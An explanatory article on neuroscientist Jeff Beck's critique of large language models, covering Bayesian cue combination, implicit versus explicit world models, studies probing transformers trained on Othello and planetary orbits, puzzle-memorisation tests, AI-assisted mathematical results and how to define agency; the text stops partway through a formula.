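# Jeff Beck on large language models, world models and reasoning

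## Who Jeff Beck is and the Bayesian ideas he starts from

Jeff Beck is a mathematician turned computational neuroscientist and a founder of Noumenal Labs, a small company that develops AI for robots. He criticizes large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Developers train LLMs on text, first to predict what comes next and then, usually, with feedback and rewards. Beck thinks LLMs predict very well but lack the explicit models of objects and of cause and effect that people think with. His criticism is part of a wider debate about whether a machine that has learned to predict has also learned how the world works, and whether the difference matters when it has to reason, invent or act.

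Beck did his PhD in mathematics at Northwestern University, where he studied pattern formation and complex systems. He worked in particular on combustion synthesis, which he explained in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025) as the burning of things that never turn into gas. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), his recent work with Maxwell Ramstead, cites a paper on solid flames that he published with V. A. Volpert in 2003. He then moved to neuroscience and worked with Alexandre Pouget, Peter Latham and Wei Ji Ma on how neurons could represent probabilities. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), which Beck co-wrote, lists him as affiliated with both Noumenal Labs and the Department of Neurobiology at Duke University.

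Noumenal Labs (2025) introduced itself on January 20, 2025, in a post that listed causal physics discovery and continual learning among its interests. According to Capital Factory's *Noumenal Labs*, an undated investor profile, the company has raised $1.4 million, and its first commercial partnership is to manage vegetation on Texas solar farms with autonomous machines. So Beck is building, and hopes to sell, the alternative he recommends. His verdict on language models may still be right, but it also promotes his own approach, so evidence he did not pick should count for more than usual.

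Beck has set out his views at greatest length in four interviews with Tim Scarfe, who hosts a machine learning podcast. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2023) came out on October 16, 2023, and another followed on April 10, 2025. The interview on the Bayesian brain appeared on December 31, 2025, and Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026) on January 25, 2026. The last two contain the same line about a world in which robots can do everything, so they probably come from a single session. Release dates may trail recording dates, perhaps by a good deal, so some of what Beck says about "current" systems may have been a little old when listeners first heard it.

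### Bayes as a picture of science

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. One starts with some hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior. One also needs, for each hypothesis, a generative model: a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce the data. Without it there is no way to work out how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

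P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(H | D) is the revised probability, or posterior. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the two seem equally likely at first. It then comes up heads three times. A fair coin does that one time in eight, while a two-headed coin always does, so the odds are now eight to one that the coin is two-headed, and the probability has risen from 1/2 to 8/9.

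The hidden causes in such a model are latent variables, quantities that are not observed directly but inferred because they help explain the data. Beck's favourite example is momentum. A video of a moving ball shows only positions, but once momentum is included, the present state is enough to predict the next one without remembering the whole past. Beck says he is agnostic about whether momentum really exists or is just a convenient choice. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that science is about prediction and data compression and nothing else.

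Beck is much less agnostic about Bayes, which he calls the only right way to think about how the world works. He traces this conviction to a talk by the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani on the Dirichlet process, a method for sorting data into groups without fixing their number beforehand. In its usual form, the prior probability that a new observation joins an existing group is proportional to the number of members in that group, and the prior probability that it starts a new group is proportional to a constant, α. With groups of six and three and α set to 1, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The method then multiplies each by how well the observation fits. If the observation looks nothing like either existing group, a new group can be the most probable choice despite its small prior. Beck heard this as a summary of how science works, in which scientists ask how closely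 new data resemble old data, decide whether to group them together, and build and test theories along the way.

The picture is attractive but leaves a lot out. The method shows when the old categories have stopped working, but not what the new theory should be, which is often the hard part for a working scientist. Exact Bayesian inference is also infeasible for most realistic problems. Beck accepts this, saying outright that one will never do it exactly, and trusts in better approximations.

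### Is the brain Bayesian?

Beck himself studied how the brain might carry out such calculations. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that other people's behavioural work, above all experiments on cue combination, convinced him that the brain does carry them out. In these experiments, a person has to merge two pieces of information about the same thing, one more reliable than the other.

Say that someone is judging the size of an object. Sight says 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm; touch says 14 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and no size is more likely than another at the outset, Bayes' rule says to weight each cue by its inverse variance, that is, by one over the square of its standard deviation. Sight gets 1/1² = 1 and touch gets 1/2² = 0.25. Divide by the total of 1.25 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

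estimate = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 cm

standard deviation = √(1 / 1.25) ≈ 0.89 cm

The combined estimate is more precise than sight alone, even though touch is less reliable than sight. A plain average gives 12 cm with a standard deviation of about 1.12, which is less precise than using sight alone. Experimenters can therefore test which strategy people use, because the strategies differ in both the estimates they produce and how much those estimates vary.

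The classic test with sight and touch is Ernst and Banks's *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002). Observers looked at a raised ridge about 55 mm high, felt it between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices, and judged which of two successive ridges was taller. With touch alone, they could detect a difference of about 8.5% of the height. With sight alone, they could detect a difference of 4% when the image was clean and 20% when it had the most visual noise. An ideal observer combining the two senses would therefore give sight a weight of about 0.82 for the clean image and about 0.15 for the noisiest. Ernst and Banks then made the two senses disagree by a few millimetres to measure the weights people actually used. These came close to the predicted weights, and the precision of the combined judgements was also close to the prediction.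 Since the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, people must have adjusted the weights within the second or so for which each ridge was present. The study was small, though, and its acknowledgements name only four observers.

Later work mostly agrees. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) had 34 students compare coin-like disks by touch alone, and tested whether each student relied on the best cue, took a plain average or weighted the cues by reliability. Weighting by reliability fitted best for 8 of 12 people in the first experiment, 8 of 11 in the second and 10 of 11 in the third. Only the third experiment, which used slightly oval disks to make the cues conflict, could distinguish the strategies with much confidence. An exception is *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*,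 in which 30 people judged weight better with sight and touch together than with their best single cue, but fell significantly short of the ideal.

Beck says people are "relatively" optimal, because information gets lost between the screen and the brain, and that the system behaves *as if* it had combined the cues optimally. Behaviour of this kind does not reveal the mechanism, so it cannot by itself show that the brain carries out Bayesian calculations. These are also quick sensory judgements. How people judge a ridge's height is decent evidence about perception, but much weaker evidence about how they plan a holiday or design an aeroplane.

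Beck's own contribution concerns the mechanism. Neurons are noisy, so the same cell fires a different number of times when an animal is shown the same thing twice. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) proposed that this variability is useful because it lets a population of neurons represent a whole probability distribution, rather than the single value assumed in the standard view. In the simplest version, the position of the peak of activity gives the best guess, and the overall level of activity is proportional to confidence, measured as inverse variance. To combine two cues, the brain only has to add the activity of the two populations, neuron by neuron. In the example above, the sight population would fire four times as strongly as the touch population. The sum is then a quarter stronger than sight alone, which corresponds to a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. This is the ideal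 answer, and no cell has to calculate a weight. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) describes neural variability in this theory as a vital part of the code rather than a nuisance. The theory shows that neurons could combine cues with little computation, but whether they do it this way is an empirical question.

### Prediction, function approximation and the AI boom

Language models are trained rather differently. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, a quantity called surprise. A token given a probability of 50% produces a penalty of 0.69, and one given 1% produces a penalty of 4.6. The procedure adjusts the network's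 weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. To write, the finished model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. That loop takes about a dozen lines of code in the toy program of *MicroGPT Visualized*, an online teaching guide.

Beck calls what such a network does function approximation, which means fitting a flexible mapping from inputs to outputs without specifying its structure in advance. In the January 2026 interview he described it as allowing any mapping from x to y and trying to find out which one it is. For example, a function approximator could learn from thousands of examples to predict very accurately how far a falling stone has dropped after a given number of seconds. A physicist would write down a law with one unknown, the strength of gravity, and estimate it. Both methods can predict the fall,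 but the physicist's law also has an explicit value for gravity, which one can change to work out what would happen on the Moon.

Bayesian inference and prediction are less opposed than they may sound. On average, surprise is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so training pushes a next-token predictor towards the forecasts that a Bayesian with the right model would make. Beck says that the brain is "definitely" doing something like the self-supervised learning that gives an LLM its starting knowledge of language. He objects to how a trained network gets from input to output. Its hypotheses, if it has any, are implicit in its weights, whereas a Bayesian model has hypotheses and latent variables that its builder can name.

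Beck says he hears three explanations from people in the field for why function approximation took off: automatic differentiation, the transformer and scale. He accepts all three, but gives automatic differentiation the most credit and puts "an asterisk" on the transformer.

Automatic differentiation, which Beck calls Autograd after the software, computes how a network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Improving a network requires this information, and a large model has billions of weights. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer, but researchers once had to work it out by hand for every new design. Automatic differentiation records each elementary operation as the network runs, then applies the chain rule backward through the record, which yields every derivative in a single pass. The practice model in *MicroGPT Visualized* has only 2,480 weights, but the hand-written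 code for its derivatives needed more than 40 lines of careful index arithmetic, which one command replaces. Elliott, in *The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation*, calls the backward-running form a central component of deep learning.

For Beck, the real effect was on how people worked. He recalls that when he was young, researchers regarded backpropagation, the standard way of training networks by this backward pass, as a nonstarter. One objection was that the brain does not learn like that, which he still thinks is true. The other was vanishing gradients. The error signal can shrink as it passes through many layers, and if each layer multiplies it by a quarter, about a trillionth is left after twenty layers. Once it became easy to try new designs, people found ways around this by tinkering, for example with units that pass the signal on undiminished. Beck says nobody was going to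 find those tricks by playing with equations. In his account, AI had become an engineering problem, which made scaling possible. The history fits this account fairly well, though the mathematics is decades older than the boom. In *Automatic differentiation and machine learning*, a talk from his time as a postdoctoral researcher, Baydin was still trying to dispel misconceptions that had kept the field from using the technique.

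The asterisk is more debatable. A transformer, the design behind most LLMs, relates each token to the others in the text, layer after layer. Beck's counterexample is Mamba, a state space model. It reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

new summary = A × old summary + B × new token

Beck compares it to a Kalman filter "on steroids" (Kalman filters are the classic method for tracking something like an aircraft from noisy radar readings). Its builders scaled it up, and the French company Mistral used it to make a coding model that works "pretty darn well". Beck argues from this that much of what people credit to the transformer came from scale.

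The most directly relevant comparison supports Beck only in part. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) compared Mamba models with a transformer of the same size, 8 billion weights, trained on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, which is Beck's point. They lagged on tasks that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it, such as finding a number in a long phone book. One would expect this, because a Mamba model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and has to discard some of it, while a transformer can look back at the text itself. A hybrid made mostly of Mamba layers, with a few attention layers like the transformer's, beat the plain transformer on all twelve standard tests. So a very different design can do most of what a transformer does, but a little attention still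 improves it in ways that scale had not. A comparison at 8 billion weights cannot settle whether that would hold at the size of the largest models of 2026.

Architecture and scale are also harder to separate than Beck suggests. People could scale the transformer largely because it processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which older recurrent networks could not do. Scarfe said in the December interview that few people use Mamba because scaling the transformer seems to be enough.

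Beck's broader criticism does not depend on how this turns out, because Mamba is also a function approximator. He says that in the rush to scale, the field lost sight of the idea that AI might need models structured like the brain, and like the world as people conceive of it. He grants that the big networks must have some notion of large-scale objects, "because they work", but his objection is that this notion is only implicit.

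## Whether language models have a model of the world

A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which a system can use to predict what will happen, including the results of an action. In the December 2025 interview, Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that a very large model with the right data will obtain an implicit representation of the world "that is more or less correct". He takes the same view of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, even though he regards working with pixels as a microscopic way to model things.

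Beck objects to the form this knowledge takes. An implicit world model is spread across a network's weights, usually with no single part that represents a chair. An explicit one has separate parts for the chair, the person sitting on it and the way the chair holds the person up, so its builder can inspect or change one part without changing the others.

Beck also objects that these networks are dense, whereas the world is sparse. His example is the transformer, which relates every word in a text to every other. Most language models relate each word only to earlier ones, but a text of 1,000 words still contains about half a million pairs. Physical objects interact far less with each other. A cup rests on a table and the table rests on the floor, but what happens to the cup next hardly ever depends on the curtains. The contrast is a little less sharp than Beck makes it, because attention gives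 each pair a weight, and training can push most of those weights close to zero. A transformer can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant relations, but it has to learn this from data, while a model of the kind Beck wants would assume from the start that most things do not interact.

### What a good predictor can leave out

Beck's example of momentum, which lets a model predict a ball's path from its present state alone, shows why the form might matter. If a ball of mass m rolls freely with momentum p, and xₜ is its position now, then after a time step Δt its position will be:

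xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (p / m) × Δt

A predictor can manage without momentum, though, if it remembers one earlier position:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

Suppose the ball was at 3 m a second ago and is at 5 m now. Both equations predict that it will be at 7 m a second later, because the gap between the last two positions gives the velocity. Now suppose someone kicks the ball forward and adds 2 kg·m/s of momentum. The momentum equation can include the kick, and it predicts 9 m if the ball's mass is 1 kg and 7.2 m if its mass is 10 kg. The two-position equation still predicts 7 m, and becomes accurate again only once it has the ball's new position. It therefore works very well when nobody touches the ball, but it can't help someone decide how hard to kick it.

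The information a predictor leaves out therefore depends on what it had to predict. A network trained on many examples of balls being kicked would have to learn something about mass, and much text describes what people did and what happened next.

Beck makes a similar point with a medical example. People once believed that alcoholism caused lung cancer, he says, when alcoholics actually smoked more than other people. Knowing that someone drank heavily would have helped predict the disease, but a patient who quit drinking and kept smoking would have gained little protection.

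All this is in tension with Beck's own view that science is only prediction and data compression. A language model does both, so on that view it is hard to see what it lacks. With an ideal code based on the model's predictions, a token given a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token given 1/8 takes three. The total number of bits is the model's surprise, so training a model to reduce surprise trains it to compress text.

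One reply open to him is simplicity. When he talked to Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2026 about how to tell whether a system plans, he compared a fitted function that needs "a lot of parameters" with a model of the planning process that needs 40, and chose the one with 40. Ramstead and colleagues likewise contrast the "massively over parameterized" models of generative AI with a good explanation, which summarizes the data with a small number of variables and still predicts accurately. On this view, a fair measure of compression has to include the model itself:

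total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model

This argument works well for balls and planets, but it is less persuasive for text as a whole. Nobody has a 40-parameter model of everything people write, and with enough text even billions of weights may be justified.

Beck would like the compression to be explicit, so he admires the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that the AI researcher Yann LeCun advocates. A JEPA compresses both the input and the target it has to predict, and learns to predict the compressed target from the compressed input. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that trying to predict every pixel might make a network less able to abstract. He also pointed out that a network can compress everything to zero and then predict it perfectly. Prediction and compression evidently need some further condition.

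Beck's better reply is that causal models show where to intervene. Saying what will happen if someone kicks the ball is still making a prediction, so he can keep his definition of science as long as it covers the results of actions nobody has taken yet. Researchers can test this by checking whether a network that learned to predict one thing can use what it learned to answer a different kind of question.

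### Is language the wrong foundation?

Beck makes a separate argument about grounding, the tie between a model's representations and what they represent. He concedes that every model is grounded in the data it received, so the useful question is which domain to choose. In his account, the AI industry chose language, and connected images and other data to it, mostly because people wanted machines they could talk to. He accepts language as a convenient interface, but he does not think it is a good base for a model of the world. He calls it "an incredibly poor description of both our thought processes and reality".

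Beck's evidence comes from psychology experiments. Researchers watch someone perform a task and work out an accurate model of how that person makes decisions. When they then ask the person to explain those decisions, the explanation sounds reasonable but contradicts the model. Beck concludes that self-report is too unreliable to build a machine's understanding on.

Beck would build on the physical world instead. A single cell lives in a chemical soup and must behave as if it had a model of that soup to survive. Larger animals live among solid objects and other animals, and need a model of those. He thinks human thought grew out of this older understanding of objects, so a machine meant to think like people should start there too. Ramstead and colleagues complain that today's systems are "word models" rather than world models, and add that most species manage well without language.

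The premise about self-report is much too narrow to support the conclusion. People may be poor judges of why they chose one button over another and still be reliable when they write that the kettle is boiling. Text also contains measurements, repair manuals, computer code and records of games, and people have corrected a lot of it when it didn't match the world. Language models also train on the mathematical language of science, and Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that science advanced only by creating this language, which is more precise than people's internal models.

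The argument is also conditional. Beck says that AI should share our grounding *if* we want it to think like us. Someone who only wants a machine that gets the right answer could accept every premise and keep training on text.

In the April 2025 interview Beck supported his low opinion of language with the estimate, from Zheng and Meister's survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, that a person's behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares this with their estimate that the senses take in nearly a billion bits per second. The output figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second, which *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains with the example of typing. Someone who types ten characters a second produces about 10 bits per second, if English is predictable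 enough for each character to carry about one bit. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds no information, because the text is the same.

Other measurements give somewhat higher figures. One puts speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives 13 bits per second for conversational English. Its figure is lower because it allows for context, which makes the next word less surprising to a listener who has followed the conversation. The study used a language model to estimate that surprise. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raise a more basic objection, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports. They argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles.

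If they are right, Beck's case is a bit stronger, since people can hardly put into words how they keep their balance or catch a ball. But the low figure applies to deliberate behaviour in general, so it doesn't count against language in particular. It is also a rate for one person, who at 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day would produce about 1.8 gigabytes in 70 years. A language model learns from the writing of a great many people.

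Many current models train on images and video as well as text. In an article on embodiment in AI, UCLA Health describes perceiving the physical world, acting in it and responding to feedback as an important focus of today's multimodal models, but stresses that these systems have no bodily experience and do not monitor internal states such as tiredness. Ramstead and colleagues would answer that multimodal systems still map everything onto words. That may be true of a network that labels photographs, but Beck himself says that vision-language-action models operate in pixel space. His objection to those models must therefore be that their representation of the world is implicit and dense, not that they rely on language.

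### What researchers find inside the networks

The best-known early test is Othello-GPT, from 2023. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts what is on each square from the network's internal activity. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that linear probes, the simplest kind, recover the full board with over 99% accuracy. When researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. Larger models have similar representations. For example, Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents geographic space and calendar time linearly. So Beck is right to concede that predictors acquire implicit world models.

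A predictor may still fail to use such a model for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

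They then trained the same network to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which follows from the two masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces as examples, and it got the rest badly wrong. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. When they ran the same search on a method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

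Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks to predict it from a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained network was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the right next moves, so it had recovered as much of the board as predicting moves required.

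These results are compatible with those from Othello-GPT. A probe may find the board in a network's activity, and the board may even influence the next move, without the network using it to learn a new task. That is close to what Beck means by an implicit model. The transformer's design may be part of the problem, though. In a simpler test of tracking a position on a line of five places, the transformer scored 0.483 for consistency, Mamba 0.571 and an older recurrent network 0.782. Beck gives scale much of the credit that others give the transformer, and he may be underrating how much a network's design affects what it learns.

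Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to learn Newton's law partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together in space. Even after training, a probe could recover the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. The law of gravity depends on distances, which can't be calculated accurately from rough positions. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise during training, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

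What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it learned to represent the ellipse that the planet traces, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. With two positions, probes recovered the forces better than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces. The ball also needed two positions, because two are enough to determine a velocity. The network given 100 positions still predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

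This is good evidence for Beck's main point. The model with the more accurate predictions represented force less accurately, so a developer who selected for predictive accuracy alone would have chosen the Keplerian one. The difference should matter if, for example, a passing star knocked a planet off course, because the planet's old ellipse would no longer describe its path but the law of gravity would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

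Other parts of the result fit Beck's view less well. An ordinary transformer learned the forces without any built-in objects, once the researchers had fixed its inputs and shortened its memory. An ellipse is itself a compact world model, with a few latent variables that describe a whole orbit. But Liu and colleagues admit that the forces remained implicit. The network never produced an equation, and they found the forces in it only because they knew what to look for.

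Each network in these experiments was trained on a single kind of data, so the results may not carry over to a language model trained on text that includes physics textbooks. Two studies from 2026 examine language models themselves, using new structure introduced in the prompt. For example, a prompt might place familiar words on an invented map and reveal the map only by listing the words passed on long walks across it. Earlier work had found that a model's internal activity can come to reflect such a structure. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that these representations are "largely inert". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled to use them both for predicting the next token and for tasks that required a world model. Frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes used the words' new meanings, but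 imperfectly.

Contrary evidence came in September 2026, when *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* reported that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use such representations. If so, models can use the information but need a cue, which is a much smaller fault than having no model of the world. It would still be a real handicap when nobody has examples to offer, and an explicit model, whose variables are available for any question, might do better there.

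## Reasoning, invention and agency

If a model needs a cue to use what it has learned, a famous puzzle is a poor test of its reasoning. The solution may have appeared hundreds of times in its training data, so the model can give the answer without working it out. According to the published notes for Beck's April 2025 interview, he and Scarfe discussed theory-of-mind tests and the sum-and-product riddle, which both raise this problem.

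### Reasoning or recall?

In the riddle, which Hans Freudenthal published in 1969, someone picks two different whole numbers greater than 1 whose sum is at most 100. One mathematician, S, learns only the sum, and another, P, learns only the product. Both are perfect logicians and tell the truth. S says that P does not know the numbers. P replies that P now knows them, and S then says that S now knows them too.

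The numbers are 4 and 13, so S has 17 and P has 52. S can make the first remark only if every pair with that sum has a product that P could factor in more than one way. The sum 17 passes this test, but 28 fails because the numbers might be 5 and 23, which P would identify at once from their product, 115. P knows that 52 is either 4 × 13, with a sum of 17, or 2 × 26, with a sum of 28. S's remark rules out 28, so P knows the numbers are 4 and 13. S then checks the seven pairs that add up to 17 and finds that only 4 and 13 would have let P work out the numbers. With 2 and 15, for example, P would have had 30, which is also 5 × 6, and the sum of 5 and 6 also passes the test. With any other sum that passes, S could not have settled on a single pair.

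Now suppose P had also seen the sum before the conversation began. The sum and product together determine both numbers, so P would have known them from the start, and a truthful S could not have made the first remark. Someone who follows the reasoning will notice that the conversation is now impossible, but someone who only remembers the riddle will still answer 4 and 13. Researchers can also change the story and keep the reasoning the same. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) pairs classic puzzles about who knows what with new ones that require the same steps but are set at a safety inspection or a singing contest.

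In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) gave eleven leading models 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered ones, often confidently giving the remembered solution even though it no longer fitted.

Researchers have had the same argument about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, want and believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute. In one standard test, a woman finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 passed such tests but often failed when he made a small change that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent. Michal Kosinski then had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis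 write forty new false-belief tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Both results can be right, because a model may solve new stories of the usual kind and still fail on ones that only look similar.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer reasoning models. They wrote new tests based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had read the originals, and found that reasoning models coped better with altered tasks and wording. The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and doubt that the models have a new kind of theory of mind.

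*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examined whether models could plan and act to give someone a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than people's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, scored about 55 points below people. The criticism that models rely on mere recall therefore fits the models of 2023 and 2024 much better than their successors, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

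### Inventing an airplane

Beck thinks prediction is not enough for inventing new things. He told Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025 that an implicit representation of the world is great for predicting what will happen, but that people also invent. An engineer who knows how a wing creates lift and how a jet engine creates thrust can combine the two into an airplane. Beck says this takes a model of objects and how they relate. Without one, he says, an AI can only "retool old solutions for new purposes", and he considers even that a generous description of what a purely predictive model does.

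The difference between retooling and inventing is smaller than his example suggests. People had flown with propellers for more than thirty years before the first jet airplane took off in 1939, so the jet airplane was itself an old solution with a new engine. Beck also told Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2026 that the essence of creativity is combining old modules in new ways, as with Lego bricks, so he can hardly object that a machine only recombines what it has learned. His objection has to be that a predictor does not understand how the parts work, and therefore cannot tell whether a combination that resembles flying machines will actually fly.

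Mathematics is a good place to test this because a combination that does not work fails visibly. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

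The Jacobian counterexample is the easiest to explain. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn some numbers into others. Take a map that turns x and y into u and v:

u = x + y²

v = y

Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small area:

(∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x) = 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomials y = v and x = u − v² undo the map. According to the conjecture, polynomials can undo any such map whose determinant is a nonzero constant. The new object was a map in three dimensions that has such a determinant but that polynomials cannot undo.

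The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, a brute-force search would have more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

It is hard to call this a retooled old solution, since mathematicians had looked for such a map for decades without finding one. The people who worked with Fable may deserve some of the credit, so the Erdős result is better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

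Beck could reply that the systems behind the Erdős and Jacobian results were not purely predictive, and he would be right. De Haan and colleagues count OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, the family that includes Fable, among the reasoning models. Developers first train these on text and then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a long chain of steps, a checker scores the final answer, and training makes the successful chains more likely. This second stage aims to maximize:

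expected reward = sum over all answers of P(answer) × reward(answer)

Suppose 90% of the texts about some question repeat a popular mistake and 10% give the right answer. An ideal predictor of those texts would give the right answer 10% of the time. If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, a model that maximizes reward will give the right answer every time. The network still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but those probabilities are now a policy for getting answers right rather than just a forecast of what people would write.

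Reward training can turn a problem that a model almost never solves into one it often solves, even if it only makes the model better at finding answers that its base version could already reach, given enough attempts. De Haan and colleagues cite research that found this limit, and someone defending Beck might therefore say that the second stage adds little. But if a proof takes 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

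The results also count against Beck's broader claim that invention needs an object-centred model, because nobody built one into these systems. But mathematics suits them unusually well. Its texts spell out the parts and how they relate, and a checker can often reject a bad idea quickly, whereas an airplane designer may have to wait months for a prototype. Beck said in January that AI was mostly contributing to science by finding correlations in large datasets. He expected the next milestone to be designing experiments, and saw no major obstacle to automating them. His claim about invention is now most plausible for physical engineering, where tests are slow and expensive.

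Beck also told Machine Learning Street Talk how he expects such arguments to go. Researchers build something amazing, and a critic complains that it can't pull a rabbit out of a hat. Once they train it to do that, the critic proposes another challenge. He suspects that critics would say even a system able to replicate every human behaviour was "just faking it". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human-made language and images could lead to today's systems. Beck's own airplane test could easily become a challenge that changes whenever a machine meets it, unless he says in advance what a machine would have to invent to pass.

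### What makes something an agent?

Beck starts from a broad definition of agency. If an agent is anything that executes a policy, he says, then a rock is an agent because it responds to inputs with outputs, such as rolling when pushed. In his framework, agents and objects have the same structure. An agent is a very sophisticated object whose internal states represent things over long time scales and whose behaviour depends heavily on context.

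Beck notes that when people contrast themselves with amoebas, they point to how they arrive at a policy, which is by planning, pursuing goals and considering what would happen if they acted differently. He considers planning and this counterfactual reasoning the fundamental features of an agent, but nobody can establish from behaviour alone that they are present.

Tic-tac-toe is a simple example of the problem. One program might search every possible continuation before it moves. Another might look up its move in a table of all 4,520 unfinished positions. If the table lists the moves the first program would choose, the two will play identically in every game, though only the first plans.

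Beck suggests two ways to decide whether a system is an agent. One is to look inside it and see whether it works through the consequences of several actions before choosing. The other is to find the simplest model of its behaviour. He compares a 40-parameter planner with a mapping that has a great many parameters. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. If the planner is the simpler model, he would call the system an agent, though he stresses that this means only that it behaves *as if* it were one.

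The second method can go wrong, as the tic-tac-toe table shows. The simplest description of its moves is that it looks ahead, although it never does (whoever made the table may have done so earlier). There is also a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A common way to weigh them is the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower scores are better:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

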